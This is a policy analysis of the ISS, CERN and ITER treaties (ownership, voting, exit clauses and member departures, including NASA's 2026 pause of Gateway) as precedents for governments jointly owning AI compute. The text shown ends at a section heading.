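# Jointly owned international science facilities as precedents for shared AI compute

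## The three facilities and the question of shared AI compute

The International Space Station (ISS), the particle physics laboratory CERN and the fusion reactor project ITER are large science facilities that several governments run together under treaties. Their members include the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and most of Europe. All three have kept going through changes of government, budget crises and the rupture between Russia and the West over the war in Ukraine. Some researchers and policymakers now ask whether governments could jointly own computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), and whether such a facility would keep its members as well as these three have.

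### The International Space Station

The ISS is a laboratory with living quarters, about the size of a football field. It circles the Earth every 90 minutes at a height of nearly 250 miles. Up to seven people live there at a time, researching medicine, physics and how space affects the human body. Nearly 300 astronauts from 26 countries have stayed on board, according to *The Next Outpost* (2026), a summary by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress.

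The station began as an American plan in the 1980s with European, Japanese and Canadian partners, and Russia joined after the Soviet Union collapsed. The partners signed the treaty that governs it, the Space Station Agreement, in 1998, and the first modules went into orbit that year. Crews have lived there continuously since November 2000, as Tribou notes in *Congress' updated NASA directive seeks to extend space station life to 2032*. Fifteen countries take part: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and 11 European states acting through the European Space Agency.

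The United States pays most of the station's running costs. NASA spends nearly $3 billion a year on it, GAO reports. The partners designed the station to last 15 years, and it is now more than a decade past that. NASA plans to bring it down by 2030 and use privately owned stations afterwards, though a Senate committee approved a bill in March 2026 that would keep it flying until 2032. Russia had promised to stay only until 2028, but in July 2026 the head of its space agency, Roscosmos, agreed to stay until 2030, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* on the news site SpacePolicyOnline.com. The hardware may be a bigger worry than the politics. Air has been leaking for years from a tunnel in the Russian part, and in June 2026 five of the seven crew members had to shelter in a docked capsule while the other two prepared repairs. NASA and Roscosmos disagree about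 how serious the leaks are.

### CERN

CERN is a laboratory near Geneva for particle physics, the study of the smallest constituents of matter. According to the London policy institute Chatham House, after the Second World War leading scientists such as the Danish physicist Niels Bohr lobbied European governments for a joint laboratory as part of efforts to rebuild the continent's science. Twelve states signed the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which took effect in September 1954. The convention limits CERN to pure science, bars military work and requires it to make its results public. CERN now has 25 member states, 24 in Europe plus Israel, according to its *Our Member States*.

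CERN's main machine is the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring of magnets in a tunnel under the French-Swiss border. The magnets steer two beams of protons, travelling at close to the speed of light, until they collide. The machine started up in 2008, and in 2012 physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson, a particle theorists had predicted in 1964. CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* puts the construction cost at CHF 4.3 billion in materials. That excludes the roughly two thirds of the detectors' cost that the experimental collaborations fund separately.

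CERN's member states pay contributions based on their national income. According to CERN's scale of contributions, the total for 2026 is CHF 1.23 billion. Germany pays 20 percent, the United Kingdom 15 percent and France 13 percent, which together is nearly half the total. Estonia pays less than 0.2 percent.

In mid-2026 CERN switched the collider off for an upgrade, with a restart due in 2030. It should then run until 2041, according to *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante. CERN has adopted a much larger successor as its next project, with a first phase priced at CHF 15 billion. Swissinfo's *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* put the funding gap at roughly CHF 4 billion.

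### ITER

ITER is a fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as in the Sun. The engineers intend to heat hydrogen to about 150 million degrees, hold it in place with magnets, and get 500 megawatts of fusion power for 50 megawatts of heating. ITER is meant to show that a fusion power plant could work, and will not produce electricity itself. ITER's *FAQs* argue that no member has the money and technology to build it alone.

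ITER's seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Counting each EU member state and Switzerland, which takes part through the EU's programmes, 34 countries share the cost. The members' treaty, the ITER Agreement, entered into force in October 2007 for a term of 35 years. Members make about nine-tenths of their contributions in kind, delivering finished components and buildings instead of money. According to ITER, this is meant to prepare each member's industry to build its own fusion plants later.

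Because of this arrangement, nobody can give a reliable total cost for ITER. The Congressional Research Service, in *ITER* (2025), gives an initial estimate of $10 billion, with $5.2 billion added in both 2016 and 2024, for a total of about $20 billion. But it also puts the American share, roughly 9 percent of the project, at $6.5 billion. If the other members' shares cost money at the same rate, the total would be around $70 billion. According to Physics Today, the members price their components in different ways and do not report the results to ITER, which refused to endorse a total that the US Department of Energy had extrapolated from the American share.

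ITER's experiments were originally due to begin in 2020. They are now due to begin in 2034, with the full fuel mixture of deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen) following in 2039. The causes of the delay include the pandemic, defective parts and, in the view of the Congressional Research Service, the division of the components among so many partners. Assembly has gone better recently. By the end of July 2026 workers had lowered six of the nine large modules of the reactor's core into place, almost half a year ahead of schedule, and the last section of the reactor vessel reached the site by early October, according to *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*, an article on the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua.

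| | Founding treaty | Members | How they share costs | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | Space Station Agreement, 1998 | United States, Russia, Japan, Canada, 11 European states | Partners supply parts and services; the United States pays most of the running costs | 2030, unless the partners extend it |
| CERN | Convention signed in 1953, in force 1954 | 25 states | Contributions in proportion to national income | None set for the laboratory; the collider is due to stop in 2041 |
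| ITER | ITER Agreement, in force 2007 | China, EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, United States | Construction: EU about 45.5 percent, the others 9.1 percent each, mostly in kind. Operation: EU 34, Japan and the United States 13 each, the others 10 each | The treaty's 35 years end in 2042 |

ITER's entry in the last column does not match its members' plans. They want 20 years of experiments, but their treaty expires eight years after the first experiments, so governments in the 2030s or 2040s will have to decide again whether they want the project.

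### Why governments might own compute together

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. Shared compute is compute that two or more governments own or pay for together and use under agreed rules. This excludes a national supercomputer with some hours set aside for foreign users and a data centre owned by a company that sells time to several governments.

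The argument for shared compute starts from the fact that governments can break their promises. A government whose companies lead in AI might promise other countries access to the best models, or part of the income from them. Even if the promise is sincere, the next government can drop it after an election, and the other countries can do little except complain. A jointly owned facility might be harder to abandon. The partners would have rights in the building and the chips, and a treaty could require a member to give notice and pay its debts before leaving. Companies and researchers in the departing country would lose contracts and access. If the facility needed every member's part in order to run, leaving would also shut down a facility that the departing government had helped pay for.

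Chatham House makes a similar point about a "CERN for AI", a proposed international laboratory for AI safety research with its own computing. It argues that CERN's legal status as an intergovernmental body and its direct government funding insulate it from political pressure in a way that even national laboratories cannot match. This is plausible, but Chatham House infers it from how CERN is set up, not from what members did when their governments changed. National politics still affects CERN. Germany objects to the way CERN proposes to fund the next collider, Swissinfo reports, and the United Kingdom wants to cut its particle physics programmes by 30 percent, which threatens a planned experiment on the upgraded machine.

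The space station looks like better evidence that joint ownership keeps members in. The United States has kept people on it under five presidents from both parties. But each president may have had his own reasons for wanting a space station, in which case joint ownership was not what kept the country in. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at times when a member had a reason to leave.

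### What staying in means

Staying in a shared facility means remaining a member, paying the promised share, and doing the agreed work, but a state can remain a member without paying its share or doing the work.

The United States did roughly this at ITER. Two months after the ITER Agreement entered into force, Congress cut the $160 million planned for the 2008 fiscal year. According to the Congressional Research Service, American spending on ITER fell from $90 million in 2007 to $37 million in 2008, then rose to $180 million in 2009, all in 2023 dollars. The country remained a member in good standing throughout, so the cut would not have shown up in a list of members.

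Under the CERN convention, a state that owes more than the contributions due for the current year and the year before loses its vote in the governing council, but does not immediately lose its membership. It keeps its vote if the council finds that the failure to pay was beyond its control.

A member can stop contributing work to a shared facility while still paying for it. If the British cuts go ahead, the United Kingdom could pay its CERN contribution in full and still have fewer physicists to build and run experiments there. The work matters even more on the space station, where an American and a Russian must both be aboard at all times to operate the two countries' connected parts. A member of a shared data centre could likewise pay its bills but withhold engineers, spare chips or electricity.

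### The trouble with judging from survivors

The three main cases, the ISS, CERN and ITER, come up in discussions of shared AI compute because they survived, which seriously limits what they can show. Any feature they share, such as a long notice period or payment in hardware, may not be what kept them together. A dozen other projects might have had the same feature and collapsed, or never got as far as a treaty, and the history of these three would not reveal that. The evidence therefore has to include projects that failed and projects that lost members.

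Members have left two of the surviving facilities, CERN and ITER, without ending either project. Yugoslavia left CERN in 1961, and Spain left in 1969 but returned in 1983. The United States quit the ITER collaboration in the late 1990s and later rejoined. The United Kingdom dropped out of ITER after leaving the European Union, and Switzerland, which had also dropped out, rejoined in January 2026. That three of the five states returned is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to build a shared facility, though the departures give less reason to hope that a treaty will stop a government from leaving. The American exit is weaker evidence because it predates the present ITER Agreement and so did not test its terms.

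These departures are not a substitute for examples of outright failure, because a project that carries on after losing a member had enough other members, or enough money, to absorb the loss. A project with two or three large members might not be able to absorb the loss of one.

Survival is also a low standard for judging these facilities. ITER has kept its members for 19 years without running an experiment, and a government that wanted results by 2020 could fairly call that a failure.

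Finally, the three facilities differ in too many ways for a simple comparison of outcomes to show which difference mattered. Russia remained in the ISS and ITER after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, while CERN ended its cooperation with Russia. Russia was a full partner in the ISS and ITER but never a member state of CERN. The facilities also differ in who owns the hardware, how members pay, and how much the members need one another. With only three cases and at least four differences, the explanation has to come from the details of each case: what the treaties allowed, what considerations the governments cited, and what would have stopped working without Russia.

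## Who owns the parts and who controls the whole

The three facilities differ most visibly in who owns the hardware. On the ISS, each member owns the parts it supplied (separate ownership). At CERN and ITER, an international organisation owns the facility and the members hold rights in it (common ownership). Owning hardware does not automatically bring control, meaning the power to decide how the facility runs, who may use it, who may join and whether it carries on. Canada owns a robotic arm on the space station but does not run the station. At CERN, Estonia's vote in the governing council counts as much as Germany's, though Estonia owns none of the magnets.

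The case for shared compute assumes that partners who own parts of a facility are hard to abandon. NASA tested that assumption unusually directly in 2026, when it shelved Gateway, a planned station in orbit around the Moon. Europe, Japan and Canada had promised parts for the station and would have owned them.

### Separate ownership on the space station

Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces the full Space Station Agreement in a schedule. Under Article 6, Canada, Russia and the United States each own the parts they provide, through their space agencies. The European governments count as a single partner and have entrusted their ownership to the European Space Agency (ESA), while Japan names an owner of its choice. Under Article 5, each partner registers its parts as space objects, much as a country registers ships, and keeps legal jurisdiction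 over them and over its citizens aboard. An American astronaut therefore remains under American jurisdiction even when working in a Russian module, which is under Russian jurisdiction.

The partners' rights over the modules they own are limited. A partner must notify the others before transferring a module, and it needs their agreement to transfer one to an outsider. It must also let the others use its modules, in line with the shares they have agreed.

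Under Article 9, a partner's right to use the station is based on what it supplied. A partner that provides a laboratory keeps the use of it, minus a fixed share that goes to the partners whose equipment keeps the station running. Canada, for instance, supplied robotics but no laboratory, and receives some laboratory time in exchange. The exact shares are in separate memoranda. Partners can also barter or sell their shares on whatever terms they negotiate.

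A government or company from a country outside the partnership can use a laboratory only if every partner agrees. The partner that supplied the laboratory also judges whether the proposed use is peaceful, but it cannot use that power to deny the other partners the station's shared resources, such as electricity.

Article 1 puts the partners "under the lead role of the United States" in running the station as a whole. Under Article 7, NASA manages and coordinates the programme, fits the parts together into one working system, sets the overall safety requirements and plans the station's joint operation. The other partners manage their own programmes and write the detailed safety rules for their own parts. They can also settle a design question alone if it concerns only their own part and the agreed programme documents do not cover it.

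Joint boards try to decide by consensus. If they fail, they follow the procedure set out in memoranda made under the Agreement. NASA is a party to all of these memoranda. It has one each with Canada, ESA, Japan and Russia, while the Agreement mentions none between other partners, such as ESA and Russia. The United States cannot give away a Russian module or sell Japan's laboratory time, but this arrangement gives NASA a part in nearly every important decision about the station as a whole.

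### One vote each at CERN

CERN's members have votes and a financial interest, but they do not own pieces of the collider. Under Article IX of its convention, CERN has legal personality in every member state, so it can sign contracts and own property in its own name, much as a company can. When one of CERN's programmes ends, the members taking part divide any surplus in proportion to what they have paid into the programme, and they have to cover any deficit.

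Each member state has one vote in the council, whatever it pays. Ordinary decisions take a simple majority of the states voting, and adopting the budget takes two thirds of them. Approving a new programme, setting the scale of contributions or appointing the director-general takes two thirds of all members, or 17 of the 25, so a state that abstains or stays away in effect votes no. Nine of the smallest contributors could therefore block such a decision, but Germany, the United Kingdom and France could not do so on their own, despite the size of their contributions.

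The convention makes this a better deal for Germany than it looks. Members choose which programmes to take part in, provided that at least one belongs to CERN's basic programme, and they pay only for those. So if the council launches a new machine as a separate programme, the majority cannot force a reluctant government to pay for it by vote alone. Large contributors also have influence beyond their formal votes. Germany's objections to the funding of the next collider matter because CERN needs German money.

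### Weighted votes and French law at ITER

The ITER Organization can also hold property and sign contracts in its own name, under Article 5 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). Its council votes differently from CERN's. Members are supposed to seek consensus first. If they fail, they vote, with weights that reflect each member's contribution, so the European Union's vote counts most. The council's rules of procedure, which it must adopt unanimously, set the exact weights.

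Article 6 limits the use of weighted votes, however, by requiring unanimity for a dozen kinds of decision. All the members must agree on the choice of director-general, the staff and resource rules, the main management structure, the total budget for each phase, changes to the division of costs, loans, agreements with outside bodies, new members and proposed amendments. They must also agree on export-control and non-proliferation policy, compensation for damage, and waivers of legal immunity. Each of the seven members can therefore veto most of what could change the project. India or Russia alone, for example, could hold up the appointment of a new director-general.

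| Decision | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | Two thirds of the states voting | Consensus, or a weighted vote if that fails |
| Large new commitments | New programme: two thirds of all members | Total budget for a phase: unanimity |
| Division of costs among members | Two thirds of all members | Unanimity |
| Director-general | Two thirds of all members | Unanimity |
| New member | Unanimity | Unanimity |
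| Change to the treaty | Every member must accept it | Unanimous recommendation, then approval by every member |

The host country has control that does not depend on votes. ITER is in France, and Article 14 of the ITER Agreement requires the organisation to obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, health, the environment and security. The organisation's legal immunities do not exempt it from these laws. The director-general must obtain any French licences needed for construction or operation. Council decisions on these subjects also require the consent of Euratom, the European nuclear energy community through which the EU takes part. Even if China or the United States won every council vote, the French authorities could stop the reactor from running by withholding a licence.

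France will also take over the ITER facilities after the experiments end. The organisation first has up to five years to bring them into an agreed condition, then hands them over with a fund to pay for dismantling them. The transfer makes France responsible for a radioactive structure and ends common ownership at ITER.

At CERN and ITER, the director-general and staff must not take instructions from any government, and the members promise not to try to influence them. NASA, Roscosmos and the other national agencies operate the space station, and each answers to its own government. If the US government orders NASA to stop doing something on the station, nobody in NASA has an international duty to refuse, whereas a member that wants to stop work at CERN has to persuade the council or stop paying.

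### Who can let in a newcomer

At all three facilities, existing members can keep a newcomer out. CERN admits a new state only if every member agrees. The newcomer must then make a special payment towards the cost of what CERN has already built, and CERN uses the money to reduce the other members' contributions. ITER's council must also be unanimous, and it sets the conditions of entry case by case.

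The Space Station Agreement allows additional European governments to join the European partner. For any other country, the only precedent is Russia. The United States, Canada, Japan and the European governments jointly invited Russia in December 1993, and it accepted 11 days later. The governments then negotiated the present treaty to replace the one they had signed without Russia in 1988. A new full partner would presumably also need an invitation from all the existing partners and a rewritten treaty.

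These rules partly explain why China is in ITER but not in the ISS. China signed the ITER treaty as a founder in 2006, alongside the United States, and the treaty could not take effect until China had ratified it, so nobody had to vote on admitting it. The space station grew out of an American invitation in 1984 to "friends and allies", according to the preamble to the Agreement. The partners later invited Russia, citing its long experience with crewed flight and its Mir station, but they never invited China. An invitation has been very unlikely since 2011 because the Wolf Amendment, which Congress renews with NASA's budget, bars the agency from working bilaterally with China, with narrow exceptions. Under Article 9's rule on outsiders, China cannot even rent laboratory time on the station without American consent.

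The voting rules do not explain why the founders of one project wanted China to join and the founders of the other did not. Part of the reason may be that rockets have obvious military uses today, while fusion power is still decades from the market. ITER's treaty also made the partnership easier to accept, since no member has to hand over technology if its export laws forbid it. The treaty still gives all members equal terms for the knowledge the project generates.

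Although China was excluded from the ISS, it has its own space station. If the ISS comes down before a commercial replacement is ready, China will be the only country with a station in low Earth orbit, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Rolls Out New Moon Plan* (2026).

### Gateway, a station that never left the ground

Gateway was to be a small station orbiting the Moon, where astronauts would stop on their way to the surface. It was part of Artemis, NASA's programme for returning people to the Moon. The governments involved also intended it to succeed the ISS and keep the partnership together, though Russia dropped out after it invaded Ukraine. The United Arab Emirates also joined the project.

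Legally, Gateway was an extension of the ISS. Article 2 of the *Memorandum of Understanding* that the Government of Japan and NASA signed in December 2020 bases the project on the Space Station Agreement and describes Gateway as an addition to the existing station. The Government of Canada's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2020) with the United States has the same clause. SpaceNews reported at the signing that ESA's memorandum with NASA also extended the Space Station Agreement to Gateway. The partners were therefore relying on the legal framework that had kept the ISS partnership together for two decades, rather than on a loose political promise.

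Under the Japanese memorandum on Gateway, each side also owns what it provides, but several terms were weaker than those of the ISS. The memorandum leaves out Article 9 of the Space Station Agreement, which gives a partner use of the station in return for what it supplies. Instead, a forum chaired by NASA was to plan how Gateway would be used, and Japan's astronaut flights were left to later arrangements. On nearly every joint board, the NASA chair could decide if the partners failed to agree. The main exception was use by outsiders. NASA and Japan each promised only "reasonable efforts" to do their part, and only as far as their legislatures provided the money.

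Japan and NASA also had unequal duties if either pulled out. Japan would have to hand over any of its hardware that the project still needed, along with drawings, software and spares, while NASA would only have to consult Japan and try to limit the harm. The list of parts in ESA's memorandum, which SpaceQ obtained through a freedom of information request, is "subject to change" as the design develops.

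The partners expected seats on flights in return for their hardware. ESA was to supply living quarters, a refuelling module, communications equipment, and the service modules that provide electricity, water and oxygen to Orion, NASA's crew capsule. For this it would get three astronaut flights to Gateway, according to ESA (2020). NASA announced the same year that Canada was to provide the external robotics, including a new arm, Canadarm3.

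#### The decision of March 2026

On 24 March 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced that the agency would pause Gateway and build a base on the Moon's surface instead. He avoided the word "cancelled" and left open a return to the idea. Carlos Garcia-Galan, a former Gateway manager now in charge of the Moon base, said the station was "not required to accomplish our primary objectives" (The Space Review, 2026). Those objectives include landing Americans on the Moon in 2028, before China gets there. The two companies building the landers, SpaceX and Blue Origin, had also told NASA they disliked Gateway's planned orbit.

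The White House had already tried to cancel Gateway in the previous year's budget. Congress responded by voting $2.6 billion specifically to complete it, but the money did not save the project. Senator Ted Cruz, who had put the money into the bill, welcomed the Moon base on the day of the announcement and did not mention Gateway, SpacePolicyOnline reports.

The partners seem to have had little warning. ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, said five days before the announcement that NASA had not yet briefed him on its plans. ESA had published a new blueprint of Gateway only the week before.

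It is hard to establish how much the partners had spent by then. The best figures are American and concern HALO, the station's first habitation module. NASA's contract for it had reached $1.9 billion when the agency ordered work to stop in April 2026, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026). For Europe, *With Artemis Changes, Europe is Left Holding the Bag*, in the trade publication Payload, gives only "millions of euros", which is too vague to compare with the American figure.

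DW (2026) reports that contractors had already built much of the station. Europe had finished some of its components and was developing others, according to *Europe to negotiate with NASA on lunar missions*, an AFP report in The Standard.

#### What the partners got instead

NASA did not offer the partners a replacement deal that day. Isaacman said NASA would "repurpose applicable equipment and leverage international partner commitments" for the base, according to Deccan Chronicle's *NASA to Pause Orbital Lunar Station Project*. The newsletter Moon Monday points out in *Ignition, not yet liftoff, of NASA’s ambitious Artemis Moonbase plan* that the partners had traded their investments for seats on Artemis missions, and that some of the hardware would need more money and time to suit a surface base.

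Some of the gaps have since been filled. Canada is adapting its robotic arm to work on the lunar surface, and Northrop Grumman, which was building HALO, will reuse the module's power, communications and control systems in three demonstration missions, according to *Gateway не построят как планировали* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Luca Parmitano, an Italian ESA astronaut, will have a prominent role as pilot of Artemis III in 2027, but he will not go near the Moon because NASA has turned the mission into a test flight in Earth orbit.

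ESA had named three astronauts for Gateway the year before. In June, Aschbacher said ESA now had to "start again" on flights for its astronauts, according to *ESA Seeks European Footprints On The Moon After Artemis III* (2026). In April he had said the open questions were how many seats Europe would get on flights to the lunar surface, under which conditions, and what it would have to provide in return. The 2020 agreement was supposed to settle similar questions for Gateway. ESA was now negotiating with some of the hardware it had meant to provide in exchange already built.

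#### What Europe did next

ESA kept working with NASA and did not immediately stop building. In June it decided to continue work on its habitation module, I-Hab, up to the last major design review and then consider whether the module had another use, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Details Next Steps for Agency’s Gateway Contributions*. It slowed work on the refuelling module and began studying whether the communications system could join Moonlight, its planned network of satellites around the Moon. The same month it widened its cooperation agreement with India to include human and robotic exploration (ESA, 2026).

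In September ESA's member states endorsed a plan, described in ESA's *A call to boost European space exploration*, for "targeted autonomy" on and around the Moon and for securing Europe's own access to low Earth orbit after the ISS. By October Aschbacher had given ESA's council a proposal that combined more European autonomy with continued international cooperation (ESA, 2026).

The sum involved is modest so far. ESA will ask its members' ministers in Rome on 15 December to redirect €260 million towards new exploration projects, including a European vehicle for carrying astronauts (Parsonson, 2026, *ESA to Redirect €260M From Existing Programmes to Fund New Exploration Projects*). Part of this is money budgeted for work that NASA stopped without Europe's agreement, and the rest comes from ESA's reserves (Infobae, 2026, *La ESA deberá seguir colaborando con la NASA para pisar la Luna*). No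 member would have to pay more.

Nine months after losing Gateway, Europe has decided that it wants to depend less on the United States but has found very little money to do so. ESA's preliminary estimate for a European crew vehicle is about €9 billion up to 2036. The €260 million Europe has found is less than 3 percent of that, and it must also cover robotic Moon missions and a study of what to do with the Gateway living quarters. The main funding decisions come in 2028. Even if ministers approve everything, the vehicle will reach only low Earth orbit, and Europeans will still need NASA to land on the Moon.

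### Why owning parts did not help

A stronger partner can abandon the other governments in a joint project even when they own parts of it. The Gateway partners owned their parts and had signed agreements under the same treaty as the ISS, and an American law provided money to finish the station. NASA shelved the project anyway. ESA still owns the I-Hab habitation module, but it is of little use without a station, a rocket or a crew.

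There is good reason not to read too much into this, because Gateway was already in serious trouble. In 2025 a subcontractor found corrosion throughout HALO's primary structure, and the NASA Office of Inspector General estimated that the station could not have started work until at least 2032. The original schedule had the first crew arriving in 2024. NASA might well have dropped a purely American project that was eight years late, in which case foreign ownership neither protected Gateway nor harmed it. The partners' involvement may also be why Gateway survived as long as it did. But shared ownership is not much protection if it works only for projects that are going well, because anyone relying on it has to expect this sort of trouble. ITER is also many years behind schedule.

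The more important difference from the ISS is that none of Gateway's parts had been launched or joined together. The ISS partners own parts of a working, inhabited station that depends on components belonging to several of them. The United States could not pull out of the ISS without endangering or giving up its own modules, but to pull out of Gateway it only had to tell its contractors to stop. NASA lost money it had already spent but nothing it was using, and it expects to reuse some of the hardware. The decision would have been much harder if Canada's arm had been moving cargo around a working station and astronauts had been sleeping in I-Hab.

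Even on a working station, owning a part gives a partner limited control. ESA owns a laboratory on the ISS but cannot keep it in orbit by itself once the station comes down. This is one reason ESA's members now rank access to low Earth orbit among their top priorities.

If the Gateway partners had owned the station through an organisation like CERN, the United States could not have paused it alone, because the decision would have belonged to a council. The organisation might also have kept the American modules. But it would still have needed American money and, in all likelihood, an American rocket, and a council vote could not have provided either. It would probably have ended up with more modules in storage rather than a station in orbit.

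Europe's other contribution to Artemis, the service modules for Orion, fared better. They were part of the same 2020 deal as the Gateway hardware, and ESA is still working on them. NASA can land astronauts on the Moon without stopping at a station, but it cannot fly them in Orion without the service module, which supplies their oxygen. The modules are probably the best thing ESA has to offer when it negotiates for seats on the lunar landings.

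## What the treaties say about leaving

The United States shelved Gateway without having to leave any treaty. It is still a party to the Space Station Agreement, and nobody invoked the Agreement's exit clause, which sets out when a member may leave, how much notice it must give and what it still owes.

The exit clause is the part of a treaty that deals most directly with the worry about broken promises, though it covers only open, formal withdrawal. The three facilities' clauses differ greatly. An ISS partner can leave with a year's notice, while a CERN member must give between one and two years. ITER's members could not give notice until 2017, and one that leaves now must still pay its full share of construction.

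### The space station and the special rule for Canada

Article 28 of the Space Station Agreement, reproduced in Canada's implementing law, allows any partner state to leave at any time by giving at least one year's written notice. The notice goes to the US government, which keeps the treaty's official records. If one European country leaves, the European partner as a whole keeps all its rights and obligations, which fall to the remaining countries.

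Once a partner gives notice, all the partners must try to agree on the terms of its departure before the notice period ends. The Agreement does not specify those terms or what happens if the talks fail. Unless the terms provide otherwise, the departing state keeps its existing rights and duties on damage claims, liability and the handling of exchanged data and goods.

Canada is the exception. The article calls its contribution "an essential part of the Space Station" and requires Canada, if it leaves, to ensure that the United States can keep operating the Canadian robotics. Canada would have to hand over whatever the United States requested for this purpose, including drawings, software, spares and tools. The two governments would also have to negotiate a withdrawal agreement quickly, and the United States would owe Canada adequate compensation for any equipment transferred under it.

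Russia has no such duty, although the Agreement's annex lists Russian modules as part of the station's infrastructure, as it does Canada's robotics. If Russia gave notice, its partners would have a year to bargain over modules that Russia owns and need not leave in working order. The Agreement gives no reason for the difference, but the most likely one is bargaining power, since the United States could ask more of a small partner than of the only other country with long experience of running space stations. Japan accepted a duty like Canada's for Gateway.

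### CERN's notice period and minimum terms

A member that wants to leave CERN must notify the president of the council in writing, under Article XII of the convention. Its membership ends at the close of the following financial year, or later if it prefers. CERN's financial year is the calendar year, so a state that gave notice in December 2026 would leave at the end of 2027. A state that gave notice in January 2027 would remain a member, and owe contributions, until the end of 2028.

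The council can also hold members to a particular programme, such as the construction of a new machine. Under Article III, two thirds of all members can set a minimum period of participation and a limit on what the programme may spend during that period. Once these are set, any participating state can veto a change to either. A government therefore knows the largest bill it could face while it is locked in. It cannot avoid the minimum period by leaving CERN altogether, because Article XII makes withdrawal from the organisation subject to the same rule.

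The CERN convention does not specify what a departing member owes or whether it gets anything back. If CERN dissolved, its remaining members would divide any surplus, so a country that had left would have no claim to property it had helped pay for. CERN can expel a member that fails to meet its obligations if two thirds of all members vote to do so. The Space Station Agreement and the ITER Agreement have no expulsion clause.

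### ITER's ten-year bar and the construction debt

Article 26 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* allows a member to give notice of withdrawal only after the treaty has been in force for ten years. The treaty took effect on 24 October 2007, so members could not give notice until 24 October 2017. As at CERN, withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year. If ITER's financial year follows the calendar, no member could have left before the end of 2018.

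Euratom, acting for the EU as the host party, may not withdraw at all. This protects the other members from the worst case, which is losing the party that hosts the reactor and pays the largest share of the costs.

The ten-year bar has expired for everyone else, but the financial terms still apply. Leaving does not reduce a member's contribution to construction, and if the reactor is operating, the departing member must also pay its agreed share of the cost of dismantling it. A country that left today would avoid its share of the operating and dismantling costs but would still have to help pay for a machine it would not use. A member with doubts therefore has a reason to leave before the experiments start in 2034, after which leaving would cost more.

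ITER's members can also leave by letting the treaty expire. The Agreement runs until October 2042 and reserves its last five years for shutting the reactor down, unless France accepts a shorter period. Experiments would therefore have to stop in 2037, which on the current schedule is three years after they begin and two years before the reactor is due to run on its full fuel mixture. The council can extend the treaty by up to ten years, which would allow about 13 years of experiments, though the members want 20. It must agree to an extension unanimously by October 2036, so India or the United States could refuse and end the project for everyone without giving notice of withdrawal. The others could negotiate a new treaty without the country that refused, but they would have little time.

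| | ISS | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest notice | Any time | Any time since September 1961, subject to minimum periods for programmes | 24 October 2017 |
| When exit takes effect | At least one year after notice | End of the following financial year | End of the following financial year |
| Members that cannot leave | None | None | Euratom |
| What a departing member owes | Open to negotiation; Canada must keep its equipment usable | Not specified | Full construction share, plus a share of dismantling if the reactor is operating |
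| Expulsion | No provision | Two thirds of all members | No provision |

### Departures and near-departures at CERN

No partner has left the ISS since the 1998 treaty, and none of ITER's seven members has withdrawn from the current agreement. CERN, which is much older, has lost two members and nearly lost two more, mainly over money in all four cases.

#### Yugoslavia and Spain

Yugoslavia was one of CERN's 12 founders but struggled to pay its yearly contributions. It warned the council informally in May 1961 and gave formal notice of withdrawal on 29 September, according to CERN's *Yugoslavia quits*. CERN's convention had entered into force on 29 September 1954 and barred withdrawals for seven years, so Yugoslavia gave notice on the first day it could.

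Under the original CERN convention, notice given in the first nine months of a year took effect at the end of that year, while later notice took effect a year after that. Yugoslavia therefore had only two days to give notice if it wanted to leave in 1961. The bar does not seem to have delayed its departure, since formal notice in May would have led to the same departure date. Amendments that took effect in 1971 replaced this arrangement with CERN's current, longer notice period.

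Yugoslavia never returned, but two of its successor states have joined. Serbia became a member in March 2019, according to CERN Courier's *Serbia becomes CERN Member State* (2019). Slovenia published the convention in its official gazette, Uradni list (2025), when it ratified the treaty.

Spain joined CERN in 1961 and soon asked to pay less. CERN's *Spain quits* records that CERN cut Spain's contributions by 50 percent for 1964, 35 percent for 1965 and 20 percent for 1966. In September 1966 Spain asked for another 35 percent reduction, with no end date, and CERN's finance committee refused. Spain gave notice in 1968, then asked the council to put the notice on hold while it looked for a way to stay. In June 1969 it wrote that it had found none and that its withdrawal would take effect from 31 December 1968. Because the departure was backdated, some accounts date it to 1968 and others to 1969.

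Spain applied to rejoin CERN in 1982. Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982) reports that Spain had left because it could not afford its share of a growing budget, and that CERN now expected its budget to stay flat, after inflation, for four years. Spain became a member again in 1983 and set up a national programme for particle physics the same year. The flat budget must have helped, though Spain was also richer by then and had become a democracy.

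#### Britain's review

Britain gained more by threatening to leave CERN than Spain did by leaving. In 1985 a British review group under John Kendrew recommended staying in CERN after 1989 only at a significantly lower cost, according to Hansard (1985), the official record of the British Parliament. The group wanted to cut the British subscription by a quarter by 1991. The reasoning, as Physics Today explained it, was that if the United States built its planned Superconducting Super Collider, other European countries would want to move money there too. If it did not, CERN would probably build a new machine and attract more countries to share the cost.

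Britain then led calls for a review of CERN's management, and the French physicist Anatole Abragam chaired the review. By 1988 the council had agreed on a new way of calculating contributions but not on when to start using it. According to Hansard, the education secretary, Kenneth Baker, told Parliament that the government would not announce its plans for membership until there was more progress.

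On 15 December 1988 he announced that Britain would stay. The exit clause may explain the timing, because Britain had to give notice by the end of that month to leave at the end of 1989. By then CERN had approved 230 early departures and planned to shrink its staff to 2,950 by 1996. Physics Today reported at the time that the new formula would lower Britain's payments, mainly at Italy's expense. It was due to start in 1990, a year later than Britain had wanted.

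#### Austria's eleven days

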